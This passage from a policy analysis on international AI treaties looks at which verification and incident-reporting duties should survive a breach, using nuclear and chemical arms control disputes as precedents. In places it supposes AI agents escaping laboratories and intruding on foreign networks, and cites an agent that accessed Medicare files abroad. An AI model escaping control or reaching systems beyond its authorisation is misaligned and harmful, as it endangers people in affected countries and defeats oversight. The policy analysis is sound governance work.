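| US-China talks on safety at sea | Separate agreement | China cancelled them in 2022 |

The two rows on conventional forces offer the best comparison, because Russia provided similar information under both instruments. It kept providing data for about 15 years longer under the Vienna Document. The comparison is still imperfect, because Russia had less reason to leave the Vienna Document, which required less detail and did not impose the limits that Russia resented.

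The launch notices are weaker evidence than they appear. A state that announces a missile test protects itself, since an unannounced launch might provoke a nuclear response. A notice that a missile has moved to another base mostly helps the other side check the treaty. Russia might therefore have kept the launch notices and dropped the movement notices even if both had been in New START. It promised to keep New START's limits on weapons even though it had suspended the treaty.

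The separate agreement gave both sides a procedure that neither had to defend or renegotiate. Officials already knew what to send, how early and through which office. Russia could say that New START was suspended and still announce launches without contradicting itself, and the United States could keep announcing its own launches while withholding its other notices as a countermeasure. India had no such separate agreement for floods, so it had to improvise a route through its embassy, and Pakistan could not be sure what India would report next.

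A separate agreement protects notices from a dispute about the main treaty, but it can also make them a convenient target in a dispute about something else, as happened with the US-China channels. Each set of talks stood largely on its own, so China could cancel them without losing any limit on American forces or any other benefit it valued. China might have lost more by canceling the talks if they had been part of a larger bargain.

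A separate agreement therefore seems most useful for warnings that the sender also wants to send. If an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in state A and state B might mistake its intrusions for an attack, A gains by explaining quickly, and an existing channel makes that easier. A report of an embarrassing accident that B would never have noticed is more like a notice of a missile's location. A may stop sending such reports as soon as relations sour, whichever agreement requires them. The US-China incident channel is separate from other agreements, but so were the military talks that China closed in 2022.

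## What happened when states cut cooperation with international inspectorates

Two rivals that inspect each other can retaliate by closing their own sites, but an international agency has no sites to close. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. These countries accept its checks under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and each signs a safeguards agreement with the agency listing the reports and access the country must provide.

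Iran's safeguards agreement has only two parties, Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It took effect on 15 May 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). A wrong by the United States would not justify an Iranian countermeasure against the agency, which has not wronged Iran. The United States also cannot punish Iran by ending the inspections, because the inspectors do not work for the United States. If B owed access to an agency under a similar agreement, it would still owe that access after A suspended its own duties.

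In the treaty data that Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied, multilateral treaties rely on an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time, and two-party treaties do so 4.9% of the time. Institutions use cameras, seals and other remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other.

Inspectors need the host government to let them in, and their cameras record only while the government leaves them in place. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024), a study of security agreements written for AI policymakers, explains that the IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but has no power to punish one.

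### The rule Iran tried to suspend

The International Atomic Energy Agency and each country settle the details of safeguards in subsidiary arrangements. Code 3.1 of these arrangements sets the deadline for giving the agency the design of a new nuclear facility. The original version normally allowed a country to wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. The modified version requires the first information as soon as the government decides to build. Iran accepted the modified version in 2003.

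In March 2007, days after the Security Council tightened sanctions, Iran told the IAEA that it was suspending the modified version of its subsidiary arrangements and returning to the original. The IAEA replied that neither side could change or suspend the arrangements unilaterally, and that the safeguards agreement had no mechanism for suspending them. *Communication Dated 5 March 2014 Received from the Permanent Mission* (2014), from Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA, describes the earlier compliance as voluntary and the UN resolutions as illegal. Even if the resolutions were illegal, the Security Council had adopted them, whereas Iran's arrangements were with the IAEA.

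The agency's legal adviser told its board of governors in 2009 that Iran was acting inconsistently with the subsidiary arrangements. But he found it difficult to conclude that following the older version of those arrangements was itself a breach of the safeguards agreement, because the agency had accepted that version for about two decades. A state may therefore be able to break a detailed rule without giving other states grounds to find that it breached the agreement itself.

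The dispute had practical consequences in September 2009, when Iran disclosed an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Iran said it had decided in 2007 to build the plant, after returning to the original rule. By that rule it was reporting early, it argued, but the agency considered the report late.

Iran resumed applying the modified reporting rule under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped on 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The rule requires a state to submit the first design information for a nuclear facility when it decides to build it. In June 2025 Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day Israel began bombing Iran. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* reported that in November 2026 the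 agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. If Iran had still been applying the modified rule when it decided to build the plant, inspectors might at least have known where to look.

### What the nuclear deal said about ceasing commitments

In the 2015 deal, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit uranium enrichment and accept more monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The monitoring included inspections under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access well beyond declared nuclear facilities. Iran had signed the protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, so Iran promised to apply the protocol provisionally.

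Paragraph 26 of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal recorded Iran's statement that it would treat restored or new nuclear-related sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Under paragraph 36, any participant whose complaint about significant non-performance was still unresolved after a procedure of about 35 days could do the same. Neither paragraph treated monitoring differently from the limits on enrichment.

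The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran continued to comply at first, as the agency's reports confirmed, and then exceeded the enrichment limits from July 2019. It did not cut back the monitoring until February 2021. For about 19 months, Iran did what would be safest for A, dropping the cap while keeping the inspections. Other governments could see how much uranium Iran was enriching, though this did not persuade the United States to lift the sanctions.

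Iran then stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. Its parliament had ordered this after the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading nuclear scientist. Iran had some basis for no longer applying the protocol, because it had never ratified the protocol and the deal allowed a response to sanctions. Its case on Code 3.1 was weaker, since the agency regarded the rule as a legal duty separate from the deal.

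The agency and Iran agreed that some cameras would keep recording while Iran stored the footage and that Iran would hand it over if the sanctions ended. This resembles the idea that A could leave its chip monitors running and store the data during a dispute. The arrangement did not work in Iran's case, because the sanctions stayed and the agency never received a complete record. According to Crisis Group, Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, warned in September 2021 that Iran's failure to allow access to the equipment was "seriously compromising" the agency's ability to keep track of Iran's nuclear activities. In June 2022, after the board criticised Iran over undeclared nuclear material, Iran removed 27 cameras that the agency had installed under the deal but left about 40 that the basic safeguards agreement required.

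If A wants to preserve its own record this way, it should give the data, perhaps encrypted, to someone it does not control.

### After the 2025 strikes

The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, citing the country's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. The agency stopped inspections when the attacks began, so Iran did not cause the first interruption. The agency withdrew its staff for safety by the end of the month, and its director general, Rafael Grossi, later called the suspension "inevitable" (IAEA (2025)).

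Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on 2 July 2025. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, replied that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. On 9 September, he and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran then admitted inspectors to almost all the undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran*. On 20 November, the IAEA's board demanded information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

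UN sanctions had meanwhile returned on 27 September 2025, New York time. Britain, France and Germany had started the deal's procedure for restoring them on 28 August, which gave the Security Council 30 days to vote to keep the sanctions relief, and the Council did not do so. No permanent member could veto the sanctions' return, but the procedure could not make governments enforce sanctions they considered invalid. China, Iran and Russia called the procedure legally flawed in a letter to Grossi, which IRNA's *Invocation of snapback is legally flawed* (2025) reproduces.

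The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and inspectors have since visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Murphy (2026) writes that the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September, the first such report in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026). The agency's statute requires the board to report a finding of non-compliance, but the board had delayed since June 2025 to give Iran more time, according to a UK government statement (2026). Iran could not block the report because no single state has a veto on the board, but the board still took 15 months to send it.

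Iran reduced its cooperation repeatedly after pressure from others:

| When | What others did | What Iran did |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council | Stopped applying the Additional Protocol |
| March 2007 | The Security Council tightened sanctions | Returned to the original Code 3.1 |
| February 2021 | The United States kept its sanctions in place | Stopped applying the protocol and modified Code 3.1 |
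| June 2022 | The board criticised Iran | Removed 27 cameras |
| July 2025 | Israel and the United States had bombed nuclear sites | Passed a law suspending cooperation |
| November 2025 | The board demanded information about uranium | Ended the Cairo agreement |

An international inspectorate therefore does not end reciprocity between states. Iran could not stop inspections in the United States, but it could still bargain with access to its own sites.

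### Iran's legal argument

Iran now denies that it has suspended safeguards, though it claims a full legal right to do so. Its mission in Vienna set out this position in a November 2026 note, published by the Iranian news agency Young Journalists Club. The mission called the missing inspections a temporary, good-faith postponement, saying that attacks and threats had made normal inspections impossible. It added that the safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime.

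International law excuses a state that cannot perform a duty because of events beyond its control, while those events last. That might excuse Iran from giving inspectors access to a collapsed tunnel or a site under bombardment, but it is a weaker excuse for the 13 declared facilities that, according to the IAEA, the June 2025 attacks did not affect. Iran admitted inspectors in Tehran in 2025 and at Bushehr in 2026, which suggests that some visits were possible when it wanted them.

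Iran also fears that its enemies will use the inspectors' findings to choose targets. The United States sits on the agency's board and sees its confidential reports. It has offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran says could tempt inspectors to spy. Military action has followed the agency's findings twice since June 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Even a government with nothing to hide might now hesitate to admit inspectors, though this sequence does not show that the findings caused the attacks.

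By bombing a suspected site, A would make B's refusal to admit inspectors much weaker evidence of cheating. If 45% of honest states would turn inspectors away, a refusal raises A's estimate of the probability that B is cheating from 46% to 63%. If 80% of honest states and 90% of cheating ones would refuse while under attack, the same refusal raises it only to 49%.

On 18 November 2026, Iran, Russia and China said that full inspections depended on an end to attacks and threats and on credible guarantees, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The next day, the United States, Britain, France and Germany said that no state could unilaterally suspend a safeguards agreement. Grossi has proposed gradual steps, which seem more realistic than a full return to inspections while the threat of war continues.

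### What the agency can no longer establish

Continuity of knowledge is an unbroken record showing that material the inspectors measured is still in place and unaltered. Inspectors maintain the record with seals, cameras, accounts and repeated visits. If the record has a gap, they have to measure everything again, and they can never reconstruct some of the missing information.

On 13 June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kilograms of it. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one weapon, so the whole stock would be enough for about ten if Iran enriched it further. The agency normally checks such material every month, but by November 2026 it had not done so for 17 months. It could not say where the stock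 was, or where another 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium was.

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says that Iran's enriched uranium probably survived the June 2025 strikes. If inspectors return, they can weigh what they find, but if 50 kilograms are missing, they may be unable to tell whether the material is under rubble or in a secret plant. Satellite images help only a little. The IAEA saw regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium, but not what the vehicles carried.

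The gap is older and worse for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors have not visited the workshops that make them since February 2021. If Iran let inspectors into its declared plants, they could count the machines there but would not know how many others Iran had built and moved. The agency has said it cannot restore this part of the record. Without the Additional Protocol, it also cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear material.

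AI chips are more like centrifuges than uranium in this respect, because a state can keep acquiring them during the gap. Suppose an agency counts 500,000 chips in B and then loses access for a year, during which B could acquire up to 10,000 a month. When inspectors return, they count 560,000. B may have acquired 60,000 chips, or it may have acquired 120,000 and hidden half. At the speed assumed for B's undeclared site, 60,000 hidden chips could reach the training cap in about 480 days. Factory and customs records in other countries might narrow the uncertainty.

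### North Korea's refusal and withdrawal

The International Atomic Energy Agency began inspecting North Korea in 1992. North Korea said it had separated plutonium from spent nuclear fuel only once, but the inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had done so several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites that it suspected held waste from this work. This was a request for a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine visits in a safeguards agreement. The United States supported the request by showing the agency's board satellite photographs.

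North Korea refused, saying the sites were military, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only asked it to reconsider. In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors select and measure the ones that would have helped establish how much plutonium it had made earlier. The agency told the Security Council that it had lost the chance to make those measurements. A state could destroy evidence in much the same way by deleting the logs of an old training run.

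The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal on three months' notice. North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal on 11 June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect, and later agreed to freeze its plutonium programme under monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The freeze collapsed in December 2002, when North Korea removed the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, since only one day of the old notice remained.

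Other governments disputed this calculation. The NPT has no provision for pausing a notice of withdrawal, so they argued that North Korea had cancelled its notice in 1993 and needed to give a new one. In that case, the withdrawal could not have taken effect before April 2003. The Vienna Convention partly supports them, because it lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect but has no provision for pausing one. The board maintained in early 2003 that the safeguards agreement was still in force. NPT members never settled the question, and officials at their conferences set North Korea's nameplate aside to avoid a decision.

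The dispute had little effect on inspections because the inspectors had already left. The Security Council imposed sanctions over North Korea's nuclear programme only after the country tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009, and the agency has since relied mainly on satellite images. The agency had detected the original problem within months, but neither it nor the Security Council got inspectors into the two sites.

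### Syria's lost vote

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared weapons at 26 locations. Investigators from the OPCW, which administers the convention, later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. In 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, but Syria did not comply.

On 21 April 2021 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. They had never imposed this penalty before. Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them suspend a state's "rights and privileges" until it complies, but the state keeps all its duties, so Syria still had to declare its weapons and admit inspectors.

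Syria's penalty, the loss of its voting rights, was "largely symbolic", according to i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Bashar al-Assad's government kept obstructing the inspectors, and talks over its incomplete declaration stalled when it refused a visa to one of the OPCW's experts. The government had been willing to use sarin, so it was unlikely to change course to regain a vote.

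Cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government opened undeclared sites, and in May 2026 the organisation announced that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had been found there (AP, 2026). Inspectors now have a permanent presence in the country and can interview witnesses, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). On 9 July 2026, the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights and approved plans to destroy some of the weapons. The organisation has reason to believe that Assad left about 100 sites undeclared.

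Syria resumed cooperation mainly because its government changed. But its duties had stayed in force, so the new leaders did not have to negotiate another treaty before inspectors could start work. Restoring the vote also gave the organisation an easy way to reward them. In an AI agreement, suspending B's vote would probably need to be combined with taking away something B values more, such as access to chips.

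### The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents

The closest precedent for an AI incident-reporting duty is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for about 68 hours, and announced the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the convention five months after the accident, and it took effect in October 1986.

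The convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect another state's radiological safety. It covers civilian and most military facilities, including those of private companies under a state's jurisdiction. States may choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

The government must then do the following:

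- "Forthwith" notify the states that are or may be physically affected, either directly or through the IAEA, and notify the agency itself. The notice gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location.
- Promptly supply the information it has that could help limit the harm, including the likely cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather and any protective measures.
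- Send updates as the situation develops, and respond promptly to an affected state's questions.

The agency passes the information on to its members and to other states that may be affected. Each party names an office to send and receive notices, and the agency's contact point must be available at all times. Under such an arrangement, A could withhold a warning from B only by also withholding it from the agency and C.

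The convention does not define how soon "forthwith" is, and the state where the accident happens is the first to judge whether it could matter abroad. In April 2011 the operator of Japan's damaged Fukushima plant released thousands of tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea. South Korea complained that Japan had not told it beforehand. Japan had been informing the agency about the accident, but held that this release posed too little danger abroad to trigger the convention.

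In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive material that does not occur naturally. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked governments for information, and none admitted to an accident. Scientists traced the probable source to the southern Urals in Russia, but Russia denied responsibility. The concentrations over Europe were too low to harm anyone, so even a state that knew it was the source could have argued that the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident did not require it to report the release. The convention also gives the IAEA no right to inspect a suspected source.

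Governments may also cut off data that would reveal an accident. In August 2019, an explosion during a Russian missile test near Nyonoksa killed several people. Over the following days, several Russian radiation-monitoring stations stopped sending data to the organisation in Vienna that is preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to take effect. Russia said that sending the data was voluntary, and this claim had some merit because the treaty has never entered into force.

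Iran, by contrast, reported attacks on its nuclear sites while still refusing inspectors access to its enrichment plants. In March and April 2026 it told the IAEA four times about attacks on the Bushehr site, one of which damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor. It also reported attacks at Natanz. Iran wanted the world to know about the attacks, so reporting them served its interests in a way that inspections did not. The IAEA could check some of the damage from satellite images, but an AI agency would often have no similar way to see what happened inside a computer network.

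An AI version of the convention would need a different threshold. Radiation takes time to cross a border and outsiders can measure it, whereas an escaped agent can reach another country in seconds and leave falsified logs. The OpenAI agent that opened Medicare files had crossed a border from the start, but Australia might still have struggled to prove a significant effect on its safety. Triolo's suggested trigger, unauthorised access to systems abroad, would cover that case without anyone first having to estimate the harm.

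### What an agency would change for A, B and C

An international agency best protects verification when the party in breach is not the state being inspected. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, yet inspectors were still visiting Iranian facilities almost daily until June 2025. Iran ended the extra monitoring under the deal long before it restricted the basic safeguards. It may have kept those safeguards partly because ending them would have looked like a decision to build a weapon, so their legal design is probably not the only reason they lasted.

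An agency offers much less protection against a government that has decided to hide something or believes that inspections will help its enemies attack it. Such a government could bar inspectors from its site whether they worked for another state or for an agency. This would be easier if it had a powerful ally on the body that enforces the agreement.

When one state shuts out inspectors, inspections in other states can continue. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. No other country appears to have shut its inspectors out because North Korea or Iran did. If state B expelled an AI agency's inspectors, state A would still owe the agency access to its own data centres, so C would lose inspection findings about B but not about A.

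## Deciding which duties to protect

General international law would let a party suspend most of its verification duties after another party's material breach, and in past disputes governments usually stopped providing information before they abandoned limits. A treaty can prevent this by protecting some duties from suspension. The drafter has to decide which ones are worth protecting.

A search found no published work that addresses this question directly for AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023. It has headings for verification, auditing and incentives, but none for suspending duties after a breach. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the response to potential violations as an open research question and describes the US government as best placed to answer it. In the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues,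 the articles on verification, disputes and withdrawal do not forbid a party to stop verification because another has cheated. The arguments and recommendations below are therefore the author's inferences from treaty law, past disputes and game theory, except where a source is credited.

### The case for protection

A needs inspections to prove its case against B, and it may need them to defend itself. B will probably respond with an accusation of its own, which A can rebut convincingly only if outsiders have been visiting A's data centres all along. Inspections are also needed when the dispute ends. Suppose B says it has dismantled its hidden site, and A, which had suspended the cap, promises to respect it again. Inspectors must check that both have done what they said. They can start at once if they stayed throughout the dispute, but otherwise they must first find out what each side built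 in their absence.

Incident notices have a different justification. A warning about an escaped agent protects hospitals in B, which need it just as much if B's government has cheated. Withholding notices is also a poor way to put pressure on B. Suppose laboratories in A have a serious escape once every five years on average, and A withholds notices for six months. The chance of an escape in that time is about 10%, so B will probably lose nothing and has little reason to give in. If an escape does happen, it will harm people who had no part in the dispute.

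C relies on the same information. A and B can watch each other with satellites and intelligence services, but a smaller country like C may have neither. If A closes its data centres to inspectors, C could lose its only means of checking on A. In a treaty with 50 parties, a dispute between two of them could cut the other 48 off from this information.

Continued checking also limits the damage from a false accusation. Suppose B is innocent and inspectors have a 60% chance each quarter of finding enough evidence to clear it. The dispute will last five months on average. Now suppose A shuts out B's inspectors and B shuts out A's in response, leaving only satellites to gather evidence. If they give a 10% chance each quarter of clearing B, the average rises to two and a half years. These chances are invented, but the gap is plausible because satellite images don't show what chips are doing.

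### The loss of leverage

If a duty is protected, A can no longer threaten to withhold it. If B values its view of A's data centres, the prospect of losing that view might stop B from cheating, or persuade it to open the hidden site.

A could still put pressure on B in other ways, such as suspending the cap, restricting chip sales or withdrawing privileges, none of which requires it to turn inspectors away. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that a treaty on superintelligence might need little enforcement. It treats the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Verification would then help sustain the agreement by giving each state grounds to trust the other.

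Suppose two states, A and B, each get a payoff of 4 if both hold back, 3 if they race alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if they hold back alone. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A expects 4p from restraint and 3p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better whenever p is above 50%. Ending inspections could push p below that level and start a race even if neither state had cheated.

But if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, the expected value of racing is 4p + 1, which is always more than that of restraint. Then trust is not enough, and A needs a credible threat. Which example is closer to reality depends on how dangerous governments think superintelligence is, and they may disagree.

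Even in the second case, A's most important threat is to start racing again, which it can do while inspections continue. A state with few chips can make only a weaker threat, but B would hardly give up a secret project to keep inspecting such a state. These replies answer most of the objection, but not all of it, because nobody knows how many governments have obeyed a treaty for fear of losing access to their rivals.

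### What a cheat and its inspectors can learn

If A stays open, B can keep measuring A's computing capacity while hiding its own. B could use those measurements to work out how large a secret project it needs to get ahead. It might also learn which signs of cheating A's monitoring devices detect.

Aarne and Petrie describe a related danger in agreements enforced by the chips themselves. The chips would block forbidden work, and no state could change the rules alone. If one state secretly found a way around the rules, the other might need longer to free its own chips, which could let the cheating state build a larger lead. Protecting a duty to admit inspectors does not create this danger by itself, because that duty does not stop A from training a larger model. The danger arises only if the treaty protects the cap as well.

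Inspectors can also take home commercial and military secrets. How much they can take depends partly on how much information each check releases. Baker and colleagues point out that a compliance test could return only a yes or no, which is one bit, whereas copying a large model might take terabytes. A result of a few kilobytes could still leak an algorithm or a small amount of data.

A narrow rule needs fewer checks. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors could verify a limit on training by establishing how much computing power goes into development and how much into other work, without confirming every claim about how customers use existing models. One way to do this is to lock some chips into small groups that are impractical for training.

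Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, sensitive sites might have more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite the INF Treaty, which let inspectors weigh vehicles leaving certain former missile plants, and x-ray some of them, without entering the plants.

These replies depend partly on unfinished technology, and Scher and colleagues would begin with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. For now, protecting routine inspections means letting people into buildings, so the objection about secrets still applies to them. It applies much less to an incident notice, because the sender controls its contents.

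### Openness at home and the right to leave

A's government would have to explain to its voters why inspectors from a country that cheats are still visiting A's data centres. Baker and colleagues observe that, for some risks, a state that complies alone may put itself at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the danger. That gives A a reason to stop obeying the cap if the other country doesn't obey it, but a weaker reason to end inspections, and voters may not care about the difference.

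Past treaties suggest that governments accept deep access when they get the same in return. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the verification strength of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100, based on six features, including the number of methods used and how far inspectors could go. START I, an American-Soviet treaty on strategic weapons, scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8 and the INF Treaty at 53.7. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has well over a hundred parties, scored 18.8.

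Wan and colleagues attribute the superpower treaties' high scores to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to demand strict checks. The scores depend on weights the team chose, so small differences mean little, but the gap between these treaties and the biological convention is large. A protected duty requires A to stay open to verification and keep reporting after B has destroyed that symmetry.

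Strong verification terms did not guarantee that verification would last. New START and the Iran nuclear deal, which ranked fourth with a score of 48.8, both later lost inspections that their parties had promised.

A drafter can reduce this political difficulty, though no argument can remove it. Inspectors from an agency are easier to defend than inspectors from B. It would also help if B lost something visible, such as the right to buy chips without case-by-case approval, as soon as a neutral body confirmed the breach. A's government could then point to a penalty without closing anything to inspectors.

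A government that finds protection unacceptable may leave the treaty or never join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a signatory becomes more likely to violate an agreement that preserves too little of its sovereignty. He thinks a small loss of sovereignty is enough to have this effect if the parties cannot switch off one another's chips.

Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. He is mainly concerned that a country outside the agreement could suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so this notice period would let members respond in time. If no outsider could realistically catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

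Scher and colleagues chose 12 months, during which the departing state must help certify that it will be unable to build dangerous systems after it leaves, and must remove its large chip clusters or permanently disable them.

The notice period limits what protection can achieve. Under Finke's proposal, A could lawfully shut out all inspectors four months after giving notice, however firmly the treaty protected inspections. By then, B's hidden site would have performed about 60% of the operations the cap allows. There would still have been time to settle the accusation before B finished a prohibited run. A twelve-month notice period would give inspectors more time but might deter more governments from joining.

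Protecting duties can also make a treaty more attractive, because a state has more reason to join if a dispute between two others cannot cut off its information. Nobody has measured whether this outweighs the risk of withdrawal, so that objection stands, as does the one about domestic politics. Both are reasons to protect a few duties firmly rather than all of them.

### Sorting the duties

A duty should have full protection if withholding performance could cause irreparable harm or would remove the means of settling the dispute, and if the parties can limit the secrets it exposes. If a duty has conditional protection, A must keep performing it but may restrict what B receives or stop after a set time. The ordinary law on suspension and countermeasures applies to duties with no protection.

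The last column of the table is a judgement, and a drafter with different partners might reasonably choose otherwise.

| Duty | Who benefits | Can A withhold it from B alone? | Secrets it exposes | Recommended protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent incident notices | People in every affected country; also A, if others might mistake the incident for an attack | Yes if A notifies each state separately; no if an agency alerts everyone | Some weaknesses in A's systems | **Full**: a late warning cannot repair the harm |
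| Routine incident statistics | Regulators and researchers | Yes, unless A publishes them | Few, if A reports only totals | **None**: A can supply the figures later |
| Declarations of chips and sites | All parties; inspectors need a starting list | Only if the register can block B's access | Locations and capacity, which could help a saboteur | **Conditional**: A keeps the agency's list up to date but may stop B's copy |
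| Continuous monitoring | All parties | Only if A can separate B's data feed | How heavily the chips work, and perhaps what they run | **Conditional**: the devices keep recording, but B's feed may stop |
| Routine inspections | All parties, especially those without satellites | Yes for B's own inspectors; no for a joint team | Building layouts, security and commercial work | **Conditional**: agency visits continue for a limited time; A may exclude B's nationals |
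| Challenge inspections | The accuser, and the accused if it is innocent | Yes if B sends the team, but the accusation then stays unresolved | Potentially the most, including military work | **Full**, with limits on what inspectors may see |
| Sharing of model evaluations | Governments that may face or use the model | Yes | Dangerous abilities and how to bring them out | **None**, unless a result reveals an urgent danger |
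| Non-interference with national technical means | States with satellites, and allies they inform | Sometimes: A can jam B's satellites alone, but camouflage hides a site from everyone | Only what others can already observe | **Full**: this may be the last source left |
| Dispute settlement | Both sides, and parties that want the treaty to survive | No, because it needs both sides | Evidence that each side submits | **Full**: without it, nobody can decide whether a suspension is valid |

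Full protection is most open to dispute for challenge inspections, because they can reach the most sensitive places. But they are also the most likely to show whether an accusation is true. If A could refuse them because of B's breach, B could refuse them by alleging a breach by A, and neither accusation would be settled. B might abuse the rule by demanding a series of inspections in A. The treaty can guard against this with an annual limit and a quick vote to reject frivolous requests. It can also require an agency to supply the inspectors, so that B's officials never enter A's buildings.

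An urgent notice should contain only what the recipient needs to defend itself. B needs to know which networks an escaped agent is attacking and how to recognise the agent, but not how A trained it. A can leave the training details for a later report, which the treaty need not protect. A has less reason to resist sending the protected notice if it has to disclose less.

Non-interference places little burden on a party, because the party doesn't have to hand anything over. The MIRI draft also forbids deliberate concealment that impedes lawful monitoring, and a drafter should protect that duty too. Otherwise A could leave B's satellites alone but build roofs over everything B was using them to monitor.

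Article VII of the MIRI draft protects continuous monitoring in another way. A party must switch off its chips if the draft's technical body cannot get enough assurance about how they are being used. If A closed its data centres to monitoring, it would therefore lose the use of them, which would discourage retaliation better than a bare prohibition. This rule must itself be protected, or A could suspend it together with the monitoring.

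Model evaluations are worth sharing, but their results are hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to the wording of a test can significantly alter a model's performance. They also quote the UK AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. If A stops sharing results, B therefore loses less certainty than it might expect. A detailed account of a dangerous ability could also help B reproduce it. But if a test shows that a model already in use in B can disable hospital equipment, A should send that result as an urgent notice.

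Incident statistics matter more if the parties use them to decide when to raise the cap. Finke considers the absence of incidents as a possible condition for this. Missing figures would delay the decision, but the delay endangers nobody if the cap stays unchanged. Public trackers can supply some of the missing figures. Finke cites one that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors.

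Routine reports often arrive late even when nobody is retaliating. Finke notes that only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris climate agreement had submitted their new national plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline. A ban on retaliation would do little to prevent that kind of neglect.

### Protection for a fixed period

The treaty could require A to keep performing a conditional duty for a fixed period after making an accusation, then allow A to stop. A fixed period is easier to defend at home than indefinite openness. It should be long enough to investigate the accusation. If clarification takes 10 days, an inspection 30 and a ruling another 30, a 90-day period leaves 20 days to spare.

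Finke warns that if an entire agreement has a fixed expiry date, developers who expect it to lapse will prepare to speed up, and interested groups will concentrate their lobbying on the renewal. B could likewise exploit a known end date by delaying its own inspection until day 90. If A then closed its sites, B would have a new excuse to keep its hidden site shut.

Pausing the period while B obstructs the inspectors would remove that incentive, but A would have to stay open to inspection longer because of B's misconduct. A better rule might let the other parties extend the period once, by majority vote. They lose the most if inspections end, and they can judge whether more time would help.

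The period also has to fit the withdrawal clause. A promise to keep inspections open for six months would have little value if A could leave the treaty after four.

### Protection until a body rules

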